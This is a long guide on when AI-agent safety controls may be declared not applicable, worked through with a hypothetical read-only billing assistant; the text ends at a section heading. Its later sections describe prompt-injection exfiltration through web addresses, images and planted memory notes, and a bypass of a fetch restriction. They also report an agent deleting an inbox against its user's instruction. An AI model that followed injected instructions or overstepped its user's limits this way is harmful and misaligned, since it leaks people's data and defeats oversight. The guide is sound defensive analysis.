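# How to justify and audit a claim that a safety control does not apply to an AI system

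## What it means to declare a control not applicable

A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a lock on a server room, a daily backup, or a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Standards bodies and regulators publish lists of controls, and an organisation that wants to show it runs a system safely records what it has done about each item on such a list. If an item does not fit, as when a company has no server room to lock, the organisation may write "not applicable" and give a reason. This entry is an exclusion, a recorded decision that a listed control does not apply to a given system.

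The reasons for excluding a control are harder to check for AI systems. A deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system) may exclude controls because the system is "read-only", because it runs in an isolated environment, or because the model seems incapable of the harm. Any of these reasons may be true, but it may also describe what somebody intended and nobody has since checked against the running system.

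Every exclusion depends on the scope of the assessment, meaning the systems, data, people and uses it covers. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard (ISO/IEC, 2022), requires an organisation to document its scope and, when setting it, to consider the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of others. The matching clause in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI counterpart (ISO/IEC, 2023), leaves out interfaces and dependencies. This omission is unfortunate because most of what an AI agent does passes through an interface to something else. ISO/IEC 42001 does require the organisation to determine its role, for instance as producer or customer of the AI system, and notes that the role can affect which controls apply.

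### An assistant that its deployer calls read-only

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. A model without tools can only produce text, so the user has to carry out any action it recommends. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands.

A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query or a calendar. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, a surrounding program runs the tool, and the result comes back to the model as more text. What an agent can change therefore depends as much on its tools and the accounts they run under as on the model.

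Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits. Under MCP, the application that contains the model connects to servers that offer it data, prompt templates and tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A tool call is short. The example for the current version contains little more than the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and the search term "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Someone who reads that message cannot tell what the server will do with it.

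Suppose a company's staff ask a billing assistant questions about customer accounts. The assistant is an agent that runs about 2,000 database queries a day to answer them. It can also search support tickets, fetch web pages, and keep notes between sessions.

Customers write the support tickets, and anyone may have written a web page. Both can contain a prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a customer might write a ticket asking whoever handles it to also look up a neighbour's account and include the balance. The model receives the employee's question and the ticket as text in the same input, so it may act on either.

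The deployer says this assistant is read-only and therefore wants to exclude three controls. The first requires an employee to approve changes before they take effect. The second lets staff undo the assistant's changes. The third filters outbound data, blocking anything that should not leave the company's systems. The deployer reasons that an assistant that only reads makes no changes to approve or undo, and that reading sends nothing out.

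### The statement of applicability

Organisations record these decisions in a statement of applicability, a document that lists each control, whether it applies, and why or why not. Both ISO/IEC standards require one, and both list the controls to consider in an Annex A. The security standard's annex has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. The AI standard's has 38, according to Gierl's *ISO 42001* (2026). NIST, the US standards institute, is also proposing overlays, which are sets of security controls already adapted to a kind of system. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes overlays for single agents and groups of agents, among other kinds of system.

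Clause 6.1.3 d) of ISO/IEC 27001 is brief. The statement must contain the necessary controls, the justification for including them, whether or not the organisation has implemented them, and the justification for excluding any control in Annex A. (Only the annex is open to exclusion. An organisation that leaves out a requirement in the body of the standard, such as risk assessment or internal audit, cannot claim to conform.)

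The AI standard places its requirement in a clause with the same number, as the consultancy ISO 42001 Consultant explains. ISO/IEC defines the statement there in much the same terms, but adds in a note that it must also reflect all the risks the organisation has identified and the controls set against them. A sceptical reader can therefore check whether an excluded control would have treated any of the listed risks. Gierl, who works for a certification firm, writes that every control in the annex must appear with a justification for including or excluding it, and that in practice most of the controls apply to most organisations.

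The finished document can be very plain. Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) gives the software company's scope, then a table with columns for the control, whether it applies, the justification and the control's status. Whether a control applies is a separate question from its status, so each has its own column.

What an exclusion means depends on the order of work in clause 6.1.3, which is easy to get backwards. The organisation has already assessed its risks. It now

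1. chooses how to treat them;
2. determines all the controls that this treatment needs, from any source or of its own design;
3. compares those controls with Annex A, to verify that it has omitted nothing necessary;
4. writes the statement of applicability;
5. draws up a plan for treating the risks;
6. gets the people who own the risks to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

Organisations use the annex at the third step, to check for omissions. ISO/IEC describes it as a list of possible controls and notes that it is not exhaustive. An organisation that follows this order asks whether any risk in scope needs a listed control, rather than whether the control sounds relevant. Excluding a control therefore means claiming that no risk in scope needs it.

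Some guidance starts from a list of candidate controls instead. DEWR's *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, from an Australian government department, defines the "not applicable" controls on that list as those that are not relevant to the business and that the organisation will not implement. These are two different facts, because an organisation can decline to implement a control that it badly needs. The confusion is understandable, since the SecAware blog's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)*, a practitioner's commentary on the 2013 edition, finds four slightly different accounts of the document in four ISO standards. The clause itself, though, is clear about the order of work.

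*The Benefits of the Statement of Applicability in ISMS Projects* (Sundaram, 2017) gives an easy case, in which an organisation that does not allow its staff to work remotely does not need the controls for remote work. The risks that those controls treat do not arise. But if some staff take their laptops home despite the rule, the risk exists and the exclusion is false.

This order means that the deployer of the billing assistant has to start with what could go wrong, not with the word "read-only". For instance, a customer's account data could reach an outsider, or a customer's record could end up incorrect. The deployer then works out which controls those risks need, and only after that checks whether the three controls it wants to exclude are among them. To justify the third exclusion, it has to claim that no risk in scope, including a leak of account data, needs a filter on what leaves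 the company.

### Five statuses that people confuse with "not applicable"

A control may be missing from a system for several reasons, most of them unrelated to applicability. The table shows the entry for one control, outbound data filtering, in the billing assistant's record under each status. Only one of these entries would appear in the record, and the deployer has so far proposed only the first.

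| Status | What the deployer asserts | Line in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | No risk in scope needs the control | "The assistant is read-only, so no risk in scope needs an outbound filter." |
| Not implemented | A risk needs the control, and the control is missing | "Applies. We have no filter yet; the network team will install one by March." |
| Not tested | Nobody has looked into the matter | "We have not examined whether the assistant can send data out." |
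| Risk accepted | The risk exists, and a named person has decided to live with it | "Account data could leave through the page fetcher. The head of billing accepts this until June." |
| Compensating control | The risk exists, and a different measure treats it | "Instead of a filter, the page fetcher opens only addresses on an approved list." |
| Inherited control | The risk exists, and another party operates the measure | "Our cloud provider filters all outbound traffic. Its latest test report is on file." |

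Only the top line means that there is no risk for the filter to treat. "Not tested" means that it is unknown whether there is a risk, and the other four lines mean that there is one.

A control that is not implemented is a gap, and being unable to operate it does not make it inapplicable. Under the ISO/IEC statement, a control can be necessary and still missing, provided the document records this. The payment card industry is strict about the difference between missing and inapplicable controls. PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), a form on which merchants report their own card security, requires a merchant to answer "not in place" when the law prohibits the merchant from meeting a requirement.

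The same form draws the line between "not applicable" and "not tested" with an example. Before a merchant may mark the requirements for wireless networks as not applicable, it has to confirm that no wireless technology is present in its card data environment or connects to it. If it drops a requirement from the review without considering whether it could apply, the answer is "not tested", and the whole assessment counts as partial. In its rules for 3-D Secure, a scheme for authenticating online card payments, the PCI Security Standards Council goes further and has assessors mark anything untested as not in place, with an overall result of "not compliant". By these definitions, a deployer that excludes a control after reading nothing except the agent's product description has an untested control on its hands. (The merchants' form does blur its own line in one spot. It let merchants answer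 "not applicable" to new requirements until those came into force on 31 March 2025.)

Risk acceptance is a decision to live with a risk that exists. At NASA, it requires a written analysis and an official who records explicitly what the acceptance implies, according to an evaluation of one of the agency's information systems by its Office of Inspector General. Accepting a risk need not remove any control from the list. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, StackAware, a company working to ISO/IEC 42001, applied every control in Annex A while accepting a marginal risk from its supplier OpenAI. It also passed some of the risk of copyright litigation to OpenAI through an indemnity and reduced other risks by opting out of model training. Acceptance can also overlap with a gap, as when a manager accepts the risk for the months until the filter arrives.

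The schemes disagree about compensating controls, which are measures used in place of the listed ones to address the same risk. The card industry's form for merchants counts the requirement as in place and requires a worksheet on the substitute. ISO's guidance for auditors, as quoted by the SecAware blog, lets an organisation exclude the annex control because its own variation has replaced it. The same facts can therefore appear as an exclusion in one record and as a working safeguard in another. The card industry's approach is safer for an agent because the record still shows the risk and identifies the measure that should be tested.

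An inherited control is one that another party, such as a cloud provider, operates on the deployer's behalf. Deployers may be tempted to record only the provider's name. In 2017, the inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management examined the security plan for the agency's main network and found that it described a substantial number of controls as "common" or "inherited" but gave no evidence that they existed.

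### Why a wrong exclusion is hard to notice

That audit also found that the plan wrongly marked several controls as "not applicable", although federal guidelines require them for every system in the highest category, which includes this network. The auditors warned that the system's owner is less likely to implement a control marked this way, and that an assessor would likely leave it out of the testing. The agency replied that the guidelines let it tailor the list to each system. The auditors agreed, but said it was not appropriate to mark a control "not applicable" without the details to justify it.

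A control that fails tends to leave traces, such as errors from a broken filter or a tester's success in getting past it, but one left out by design produces no errors and appears in no test plan. When assessors tested 334 controls on the personnel agency's network, they found 202 of them unsatisfied or only partly satisfied. The result was dismal, but the agency did learn of it. A control that the assessors skip because the plan marks it "not applicable" is counted in neither number, however much the system needs it. Many of the agency's other systems were designed to inherit controls from this network, so what the test missed there could weaken them too.

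A false claim that a control is implemented is easier to catch than a false claim that it does not apply, because auditors can inspect the supposed safeguard. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in 2026 that auditors of the US Federal Aviation Administration had found controls marked as implemented that did not satisfy the requirements. Certification auditors also draw their samples from the controls that an organisation lists as applicable and implemented.

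An exclusion also depends on the conditions that justify it. The PCI Security Standards Council requires documented evidence for every "not applicable", and where an organisation relies on one control to make another unnecessary, somebody has to verify that the first one works. Suppose the deployer excludes human approval because the billing assistant's database account has no write permission. If an administrator later grants that permission to fix an unrelated problem, the exclusion is no longer valid, but the statement of applicability stays the same and the assistant keeps running its 2,000 queries a day without human approval.

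## Which reasons for excluding a control are accepted

Published schemes differ in the reasons they accept for excluding a control. ISO/IEC does not list permissible reasons. NIST describes the kinds of reason it considers sound but allows for others. The rule is tighter for software suppliers, who must give one of five standard reasons or a written explanation when they declare that a known security flaw does not affect their product. Some schemes instead restrict which controls can be excluded, whatever the reason.

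### NIST's scoping considerations

SP 800-53B (NIST, 2020) defines baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation starts from a baseline and adjusts it to its own system, which NIST calls tailoring. It may not remove controls arbitrarily. It must account for every control in the baseline, record why it removed any, and have responsible officials approve the record.

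The baselines assume that a system is on a network, serves general purposes, holds information that stays useful for days or weeks, and has several users, some of whom are not allowed to see all of that information. If a system does not fit these assumptions, some controls may not apply. The baselines do not account for insider threats or for skilled attackers who persist over long periods, so an organisation that faces either probably needs more controls than its baseline contains. The billing assistant fits most of the assumptions, since many employees use it over a network and some of them may have no right to see every account, so its deployer has little reason to exclude controls on these grounds.

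NIST then lists six considerations that can justify removing or reducing a control:

- **Placement.** A control applies only to the components that provide the function it concerns. Audit controls, for instance, go on components that can keep audit records.
- **Operating environment.** The system may have a single user, no network connection, or very limited functions.
- **Technology.** Controls for wireless networks apply only where there is wireless.
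- **Mission.** A control may be inappropriate if it would interfere with the organisation's work or endanger people.
- **Security objective.** A control that supports only availability, say, may drop to the version in a lower baseline if availability matters less for this system and a risk assessment supports the change.
- **Law and policy.** Controls that meet a legal requirement stay, unless the requirement does not cover the system.

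A footnote describes these as examples, so an organisation may use other considerations if it can justify them.

"Very limited functions" is the closest match to "read-only", but NIST's examples are fax machines, printers and digital cameras. A printer's functions change little after purchase, whereas an agent gains a function whenever somebody connects another tool, so its deployer cannot decide just once, at purchase, whether its functions are limited enough.

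The mission consideration differs in kind from the rest because it can justify omitting a control that the system needs. For example, the deployer might refuse to have an employee approve each of the assistant's 2,000 daily queries because, at one minute per query, this would take 33 hours of staff time a day. That is a good reason not to require approval, but it has no bearing on whether a query could cause harm. Under NIST's tailoring process, if a control is infeasible, too expensive or harmful to the mission, and the system still needs the protection, the organisation selects a compensating control, explains why it could not use the original, and accepts the risk that comes with the substitute. Tailoring therefore covers several of the statuses that a statement of applicability should keep apart, since a control that an organisation has "tailored out" may be one the system never needed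 or one it needs but the organisation cannot use.

### The five justifications in VEX

Software products contain many components that other people wrote. When someone discovers a flaw in one, customers of every product that contains it want to know whether they are at risk. Suppliers can tell them in a machine-readable form called the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses for one vulnerability: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. "Not affected" closely resembles an exclusion, since the supplier asserts that a known danger does not apply to the product.

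Under *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a supplier who chooses "not affected" should add one of five justifications. A supplier who gives none must write a free-text explanation.

| Justification | What the supplier asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not contain the vulnerable component | A copy of the component anywhere in the product, for instance inside another package |
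| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there without the faulty code, perhaps because the compiler removed it | The faulty code in the version that the supplier ships |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The faulty code is there, but the product never runs it | Any sequence of calls that reaches the code, including one that an attacker forces |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The product may run the code, but no attacker can influence it so as to trigger the flaw | An input that an attacker can shape and that reaches the code |
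| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker could trigger the flaw, but a built-in protection stops the attack | A way round the protection, or a setting that lets a user turn it off |

The agency's earlier guide, CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), illustrates each one. A product written in Python and Elixir with no Java in it cannot suffer from the flaw in Log4j, a Java component. Applications that used the encryption library OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never ran the code behind the Heartbleed flaw. (CISA has since moved this guide to its archive, although the 2023 requirements use the same five values.)

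The justifications get harder to prove further down the table. A supplier can determine whether a component is present by taking an inventory, but to show that no attacker can influence a piece of code, it has to consider every input. DevGuard, a tool for managing vulnerabilities, tells users to work through the list in this order because the earlier justifications are stronger claims and easier to verify. If none of the five fits, it tells them to fix the flaw or accept the risk. This last step is worth copying because people who cannot find a true reason might otherwise choose the least false one.

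Anyone who uses the list for AI agents should know that CISA's guide covers only known vulnerabilities and leaves out attacks that chain future or unknown ones together. Harm from an agent often needs such a chain. For example, a customer's ticket, an account lookup and a web request may each look harmless, but in sequence they can carry account data out of the company.

The other limit is that CISA accepts an inline mitigation only if attackers cannot subvert it and users cannot configure or disable it. Its example is a built-in firewall that the device's user cannot access. Most restrictions on a deployer's agent would fail this test because the deployer's own administrators can change them.

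### How often "not affected" is wrong

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) collected 75 cases in which a real software project depended on a component with a known vulnerability. Security experts judged that the flaw affected the project in 22 of them, or 29.3%. In most of the others, the product contained the faulty code but could not reach it. A supplier who answered "not affected" every time would have been right in about 71% of these cases but would have missed all 22 that were affected. A deployer who excludes controls out of habit may build up a similarly good record, which would not show that they can tell which controls apply.

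The experts did not find the judgements easy. Five of them first labelled the same 15 cases independently, and their agreement was 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They met to settle their differences and agree on criteria. They then labelled separate cases, and a second expert confirmed 88.3% of those labels without revision.

The researchers also gave the cases to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the right status in 89.3% of cases but failed to flag 27.3% of the truly affected projects, about six of the 22. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 12% of them and raised more false alarms. Both models have newer successors, so these rates will soon be out of date. All nine models did worse at naming the right reason than at giving the right status, a pattern more likely to hold for newer models. GPT-5.5 got both right in 78.2% of cases. An auditor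 who checks only whether a control is unnecessary will miss some false justifications, and a false justification won't help anyone notice when a change in the facts makes the control necessary.

Automated tools disagree even about which vulnerabilities to report. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared seven tools that generate VEX reports by running them on 48 software containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run). Individual tools reported between 191 and 18,680 vulnerabilities. The two most similar tools shared 69% of their combined findings, and most pairs shared far less. The main cause seems to be that the tools consult different vulnerability databases. With counts this far apart, the tools cannot all be right, but the experiment measured only consistency and did not establish which tool was correct.

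Errors also spread to whoever relies on the statements. *Errors in the VEX corpus*, an entry in the issue tracker of the software company Red Hat, groups faults in VEX data that made the company's scanner, Clair, produce false reports. It also lists five products and services that depend on Clair. Other statements are true when written but become outdated. For *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025), researchers offered VEX files to 40 GitHub projects. Two accepted, ten declined and the rest did not respond. Maintainers who declined worried that the files would become outdated and misstate the project's security, and wanted automatic updates first.

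This work shows that careful people disagree on "not affected" judgements, and that a well-formed "not affected" statement can still be wrong. None of it measures how often suppliers' published statements are false.

### Controls that no reason can remove

A scheme can also limit exclusions by sorting its controls into tiers. One example is UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics that a developer must address in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Each clause lists more specific items called prompt elements. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives their four grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended.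 A developer can never drop a mandatory item but can drop lower-grade items with a rationale. The standard's scope statement, reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes the lists as non-exhaustive, so an argument that covers every item may still be incomplete.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, sorts controls for AI agents into three levels in *Controls for agentic systems*, part of its Agentic Risk and Capability framework. Developers cannot waive or change "cardinal" controls. They may adapt standard controls sensibly, and they should consider best-practice controls, especially for high-risk systems. For the risk that a malicious website injects instructions into an agent, the cardinal controls are to have the agent search the web through structured interfaces instead of scraping pages, and to check its inputs for attacks with a guardrail. Preferring results from verified websites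 is a standard control. The billing assistant fetches whole web pages, so its deployer would probably have to replace that tool, whatever justification it offered for keeping it.

UL 4600 leaves more room for unusual systems than GovTech's approach does. The mandatory items in UL 4600 are subjects that the safety case must address, which it may do by showing that the hazard does not arise. GovTech's cardinal controls are specific measures, which makes them easier to check but more likely to be pointless for a system nobody anticipated.

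Even a control at the level that nobody can waive can be excluded if the risk it addresses scores low enough. GovTech's *For AI Developers* has teams score each risk before they consider the controls. It also recommends a "comply or explain" approach to the controls, which is hard to reconcile with a level that nobody can waive. In its worked example, a team building a fact-checking agent multiplies each risk's impact score by its likelihood score and keeps only the risks that come to more than 9, which leaves six of 35. The risk that the agent overwrites or deletes database tables scores 1 × 1, on the grounds that its operations are "all read-only", so the controls for that risk are excluded, whatever their level.

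The likelihood score is reasonable if the agent cannot write. The impact score is a mistake, because being read-only does not make a deleted table any less serious. Raising the impact to 5, the highest score in the example, would not change the current result, since the product would be 5 and the risk would still be excluded. It would matter if somebody later gave the agent write access and the likelihood rose to 2. An impact of 5 would then give 10, and the risk would no longer be excluded. With an impact of 1, even a likelihood of 5 gives only 5, so the risk stays excluded however likely it becomes. A deployer who uses scores like these should therefore rate the impact as if the reason for the exclusion did not hold.

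AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, bases its requirements on what an agent can do. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes six risk domains, including security, reliability and accountability, and an assessment of particular agents in use. After a gap assessment and repairs, the standard's publisher tests the agent for faults such as data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and an audit follows. The tests are an important safeguard because, under a capability-based scheme, a deployer who overlooks one of its agent's tools also misses the requirements for that tool. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that a single small company runs the standard as a commercial venture. Publishers revise lists of requirements like these, so a deployer should note which version it used.

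### Five reasons and the evidence they need

Most of the reasons these schemes accept fall into five types. The table applies each type to the billing assistant, worded as its deployer might word it. Some of the statements would turn out to be false.

| Reason | Example | Evidence it needs | Correct status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is absent | "The assistant handles no confidential data." | An inventory of the data, people and systems in scope | Not applicable |
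| The path to harm is absent | "Nothing the assistant reads can get outside the company." | A list of every route out, and a failed attempt to use each one | Not applicable |
| The capability is absent | "The assistant has no means of changing a record." | The tools and permissions of the running system, and failed attempts to make a change | Not applicable |
| Another party handles it | "Our cloud provider keeps copies from which we can restore any record." | The provider's current test results, and proof that they cover this system | Inherited control |
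| Another control covers it | "A second program checks every outgoing request." | A test of that program against the same risk | Compensating control |

Only the first three reasons support an exclusion, because in the other two cases the risk exists. For inherited controls, NIST's tailoring rules require the provider to make its current assessment results available and the system owner to decide whether the control protects the system well enough.

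VEX groups some of these reasons under one status, "not affected". A supplier reports that status even when the justification is "inline mitigations already exist", which means that another control covers the risk. DefectDojo, a tool for managing vulnerabilities, separates the reasons when it imports VEX files. It records inline mitigations as mitigated, missing components as out of scope, and the remaining three justifications as false positives.

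Absence of a hazard is the easiest claim to check, but the billing assistant's deployer cannot make it about data leaks, because the assistant reads customer accounts. To exclude the outbound filter, the deployer would have to show that data has no path out, and the page fetcher may well provide one. The deployer excludes human approval and the ability to undo changes on the grounds that the assistant lacks the capability that would make them necessary.

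An agent may lack a capability because it has no tool for it or because a permission setting blocks it. If no tool can send email, the agent cannot send email until somebody builds or connects one. If a tool could change records and only a permission setting stops it, a single edit to that setting gives the agent the capability. An exclusion can still rest on the setting, but only if the statement of applicability lists the setting as a control that applies. Otherwise the deployer has removed one safeguard by relying on another that the statement does not list.

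The weakest reason for excluding a control is that the model is not capable of causing the harm the control is meant to prevent. The evidence is usually a failed attempt to make the model cause that harm, and a better prompt may succeed. The supplier may also replace the model with a more capable one.

### Why "too costly" means accepting the risk

Cost is missing from the five reasons because it does not bear on whether the system needs the control. A small calculation makes this plain. Suppose the outbound filter costs 20,000 a year and would prevent a loss of 2,000,000. Write *p* for the chance of that loss in any one year without the filter. The expected yearly loss is then *p* × 2,000,000, and leaving the filter out breaks even when

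*p* × 2,000,000 = 20,000, so *p* = 0.01, or 1%.

If the true chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is 10,000 a year, and the deployer saves 10,000 on average by going without the filter. If it is 3%, the expected loss is 60,000, and going without costs 40,000 more on average than the filter would. Anyone who rejects the filter as too costly is therefore estimating that the chance is below 1%, not claiming that it is zero. If it were zero, the filter would be worthless at any price, and its cost would be irrelevant.

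A test of a few thousand queries also cannot support this estimate. The assistant handles 2,000 queries a day, or 730,000 a year, so a 1% yearly chance of such a loss means about one loss in 73 million queries.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. It rises to 2% if the filter would stop only half of such losses. It falls to 0.5% if a leak would also cost customers 2,000,000 that the company never has to repay, and the company counts that loss. A company that could not survive losing 2,000,000 may reasonably buy the filter at an even lower chance of a leak. Someone with the authority to accept the risk should decide these questions, but they won't see them if the control is simply marked "not applicable".

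Leaving out an expensive control can still be the right decision, and NIST includes cost among the factors organisations consider when choosing controls. The correct entry is "risk accepted", with the estimate and the name of the person who accepted the risk, or "compensating control" if the deployer finds a cheaper alternative that works.

### A fixed list or free text

A fixed list of reasons makes exclusions comparable. An auditor with several hundred entries can sort them by reason, see that one team justifies every exclusion by saying the system lacks the relevant capability, and start there. Software can catch contradictions, such as an entry that gives "another party handles it" as the reason and "not applicable" as the status. Fixed labels also let Shi and colleagues measure how far experts agree, which would be very hard with paragraphs of prose.

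The drawback is that people pick a label that does not fit. Docker says in *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* that it does not use the status "fixed" for its hardened software images, because scanners may not handle it consistently. When Docker patches a flaw itself, it chooses "inline mitigations already exist", so the label alone does not show whether the flaw was repaired or is still present but blocked from being exploited.

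Lists also tend to have no option for uncertainty. In a discussion among maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, Jarek Potiuk wanted the option to answer "don't know, did not check" or "possibly not affected". Piotr (2025) replied that CycloneDX, a format for VEX data, has no state for "possibly not affected", and suggested using its free-text field to explain how the maintainers reached their conclusion. CISA's "under investigation" status does not help people who have no plans to investigate. They may well choose "not affected" because their users are pressing for that answer.

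A longer list of reasons does not solve the problem, because more labels mean more overlap. CycloneDX has nine justifications to CISA's five, with separate entries for flaws that need a particular configuration or environment. Shi and colleagues, who used four reasons for "not affected", looked at five cases where GPT-5.5 chose "requires configuration" and the official answer was "code not reachable". Both reasons were true in four of the five cases.

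Software cannot check whether a label is true. OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026), a review of VEX by people from several large software companies, reports that some official checking tools miss even logical errors. It also warns against using VEX as a policy tool for ignoring issues. A list of accepted reasons makes issues easier to ignore, because someone who wants to drop a control only has to pick a reason from the list.

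The exclusion form should require both a reason from the list and a free-text account of the facts behind it. It should let the deployer select more than one reason, since an exclusion that rests on two independent facts may still hold if one of them stops being true. The form also needs a "not tested" status, which keeps the control in force until someone has checked whether it applies.

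## What a read-only agent can still do

A read-only file is one that a program can open but not alter, and a read-only database account can look up records but not change them. In both cases the term describes permission over one particular thing. Applied to a whole agent, it can have at least four meanings:

1. Somebody has instructed the agent not to change anything.
2. The agent has no tool that makes changes.
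3. The accounts its tools run under have no permission to make changes.
4. Nothing the agent does changes anything anywhere.

An instruction is the weakest of these because the model may fail to follow it. TechCrunch's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* reports that Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told her agent to confirm with her before taking any action, but it deleted her entire inbox.

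Whether an agent has a tool that makes changes depends on what counts as a change. The billing assistant saves notes, so by this meaning it is not read-only. (A publisher's "read-only" label on a tool does not settle the matter, since nothing enforces it.)

Missing permissions are stronger evidence, because the database blocks a change whatever the model attempts. But they cover only the systems those accounts reach, so the permissions of the billing assistant's database account don't restrict notes that the assistant stores elsewhere.

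The deployer can exclude all three controls only if the agent is read-only in something close to the fourth sense, and hardly any useful agent is. Fetching a web page usually leaves an entry in the website's log, and an agent's answer may lead an employee to change a record.

The term "read-only" also draws attention to the wrong risk. Removing write access helps keep data correct, but an agent can still leak records without changing them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes access to private or sensitive data as "equally concerning" to agents taking actions they shouldn't.

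### Disclosing data in an answer

The assistant can disclose data by answering a question. If its database account can read every customer's record, it may show an employee a record that the employee has no right to see. In a similar case in early 2026, a bug let Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' Sent and Draft folders despite labels and data-loss rules meant to keep it out, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

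Access control therefore still applies, and it should follow the permissions of the employee who asks, which may be narrower than the assistant's. The deployer also needs to log the accounts behind each answer, or nobody will be able to tell later who saw what.

### Carrying data out in a web address

To fetch a page, an agent sends the page's address to the website that hosts it. The address can contain extra text, and websites commonly record all of it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that attackers exploit this by using a prompt injection to get the model to request an address on their site with private data added to it. They then read the data in the site's log. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) points out that loading an image or clicking a link can also pass data to an attacker.

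The security firm Radware demonstrated such a leak in 2025 with Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and, with permission, the user's email. The researchers sent themselves an email with hidden instructions. The agent searched the inbox for personal information and sent it to a web address they controlled, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The user did not need to click on anything in the email. Radware saw no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it.

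The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so they left no evidence on the customer's network, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Likewise, if the billing assistant's page fetcher runs on its supplier's computers, its requests won't pass through the company's own firewall, and an outbound filter there can't block them.

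After OpenAI's fix, a similar leak was still possible in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot until Microsoft closed the flaw in August 2026. A single click on a link could make the assistant search the user's connected email, calendar and files, put what it found into a web address, and fetch that address, Notebookcheck reported.

Outbound filtering is the control that still applies here, and suppliers have tried several designs. The simplest is a list of approved sites. OpenAI considers this incomplete because a trusted site may redirect the request to an untrusted one. An approved site may also accept data from anyone. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could send data only to listed sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own service, and Willison describes how researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. An approved list can still serve as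 a compensating control for the billing assistant, provided somebody checks what each listed site does with the requests it receives.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a different restriction, under which the model can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had bypassed a version of this rule in the Claude app. The fetcher could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's site could offer the model a series of links and learn private details from the ones it chose. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic then stopped the fetcher from following such links.

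OpenAI instead checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found the exact address on the public web. If it hasn't, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. This protects against data being leaked through the address, but OpenAI notes that it does not make the page's content trustworthy.

An agent can leak data without fetching anything itself. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a company's email, chats and files, asks permission before sending an email or Teams message. PromptArmor found in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that messages to the user's own inbox or chat were exempt. These messages could still leak data because they could contain images hosted on outside websites. When the user opened a message, their own software requested those images, and the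 requests could carry links from which anyone could download the user's files.

PromptArmor's attack worked in all five trials. When the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, which is more advanced than some of the models the product chose automatically, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. A more capable model may therefore do more damage with the same read access.

Removing the billing assistant's page fetcher would therefore not block every way for data to leave. The window that displays its answers must also not load outside images, and any links it shows need checking.

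### Saving notes that shape later sessions

The billing assistant's notes let something it reads in one session affect its answers in another. Suppose a customer's ticket leads it to save a note that an account is exempt from late fees. Weeks later, an employee who has never seen the ticket asks about the account and gets a wrong answer. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software security organisation OWASP, describes this as the difference between processing untrusted input and carrying it forward.

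People already try to plant such notes. Microsoft (2026) found web links that open an AI assistant with a ready-made prompt telling it to remember a company as a trusted source. It identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were promotional and varied in effectiveness, so they are better evidence of how common these attempts are than of how much harm they do.

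Ending the session stops an ordinary prompt injection, but a note planted in the agent's memory survives. The remedy in Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* is to audit the memory, purge it and roll it back to an earlier copy. Rolling back means undoing the agent's changes, which is the control the deployer wants to exclude, and it works only if somebody has kept earlier copies. The deployer should also record where each note came from so that staff don't have to guess which ones to delete.

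### Giving output to someone who acts on it

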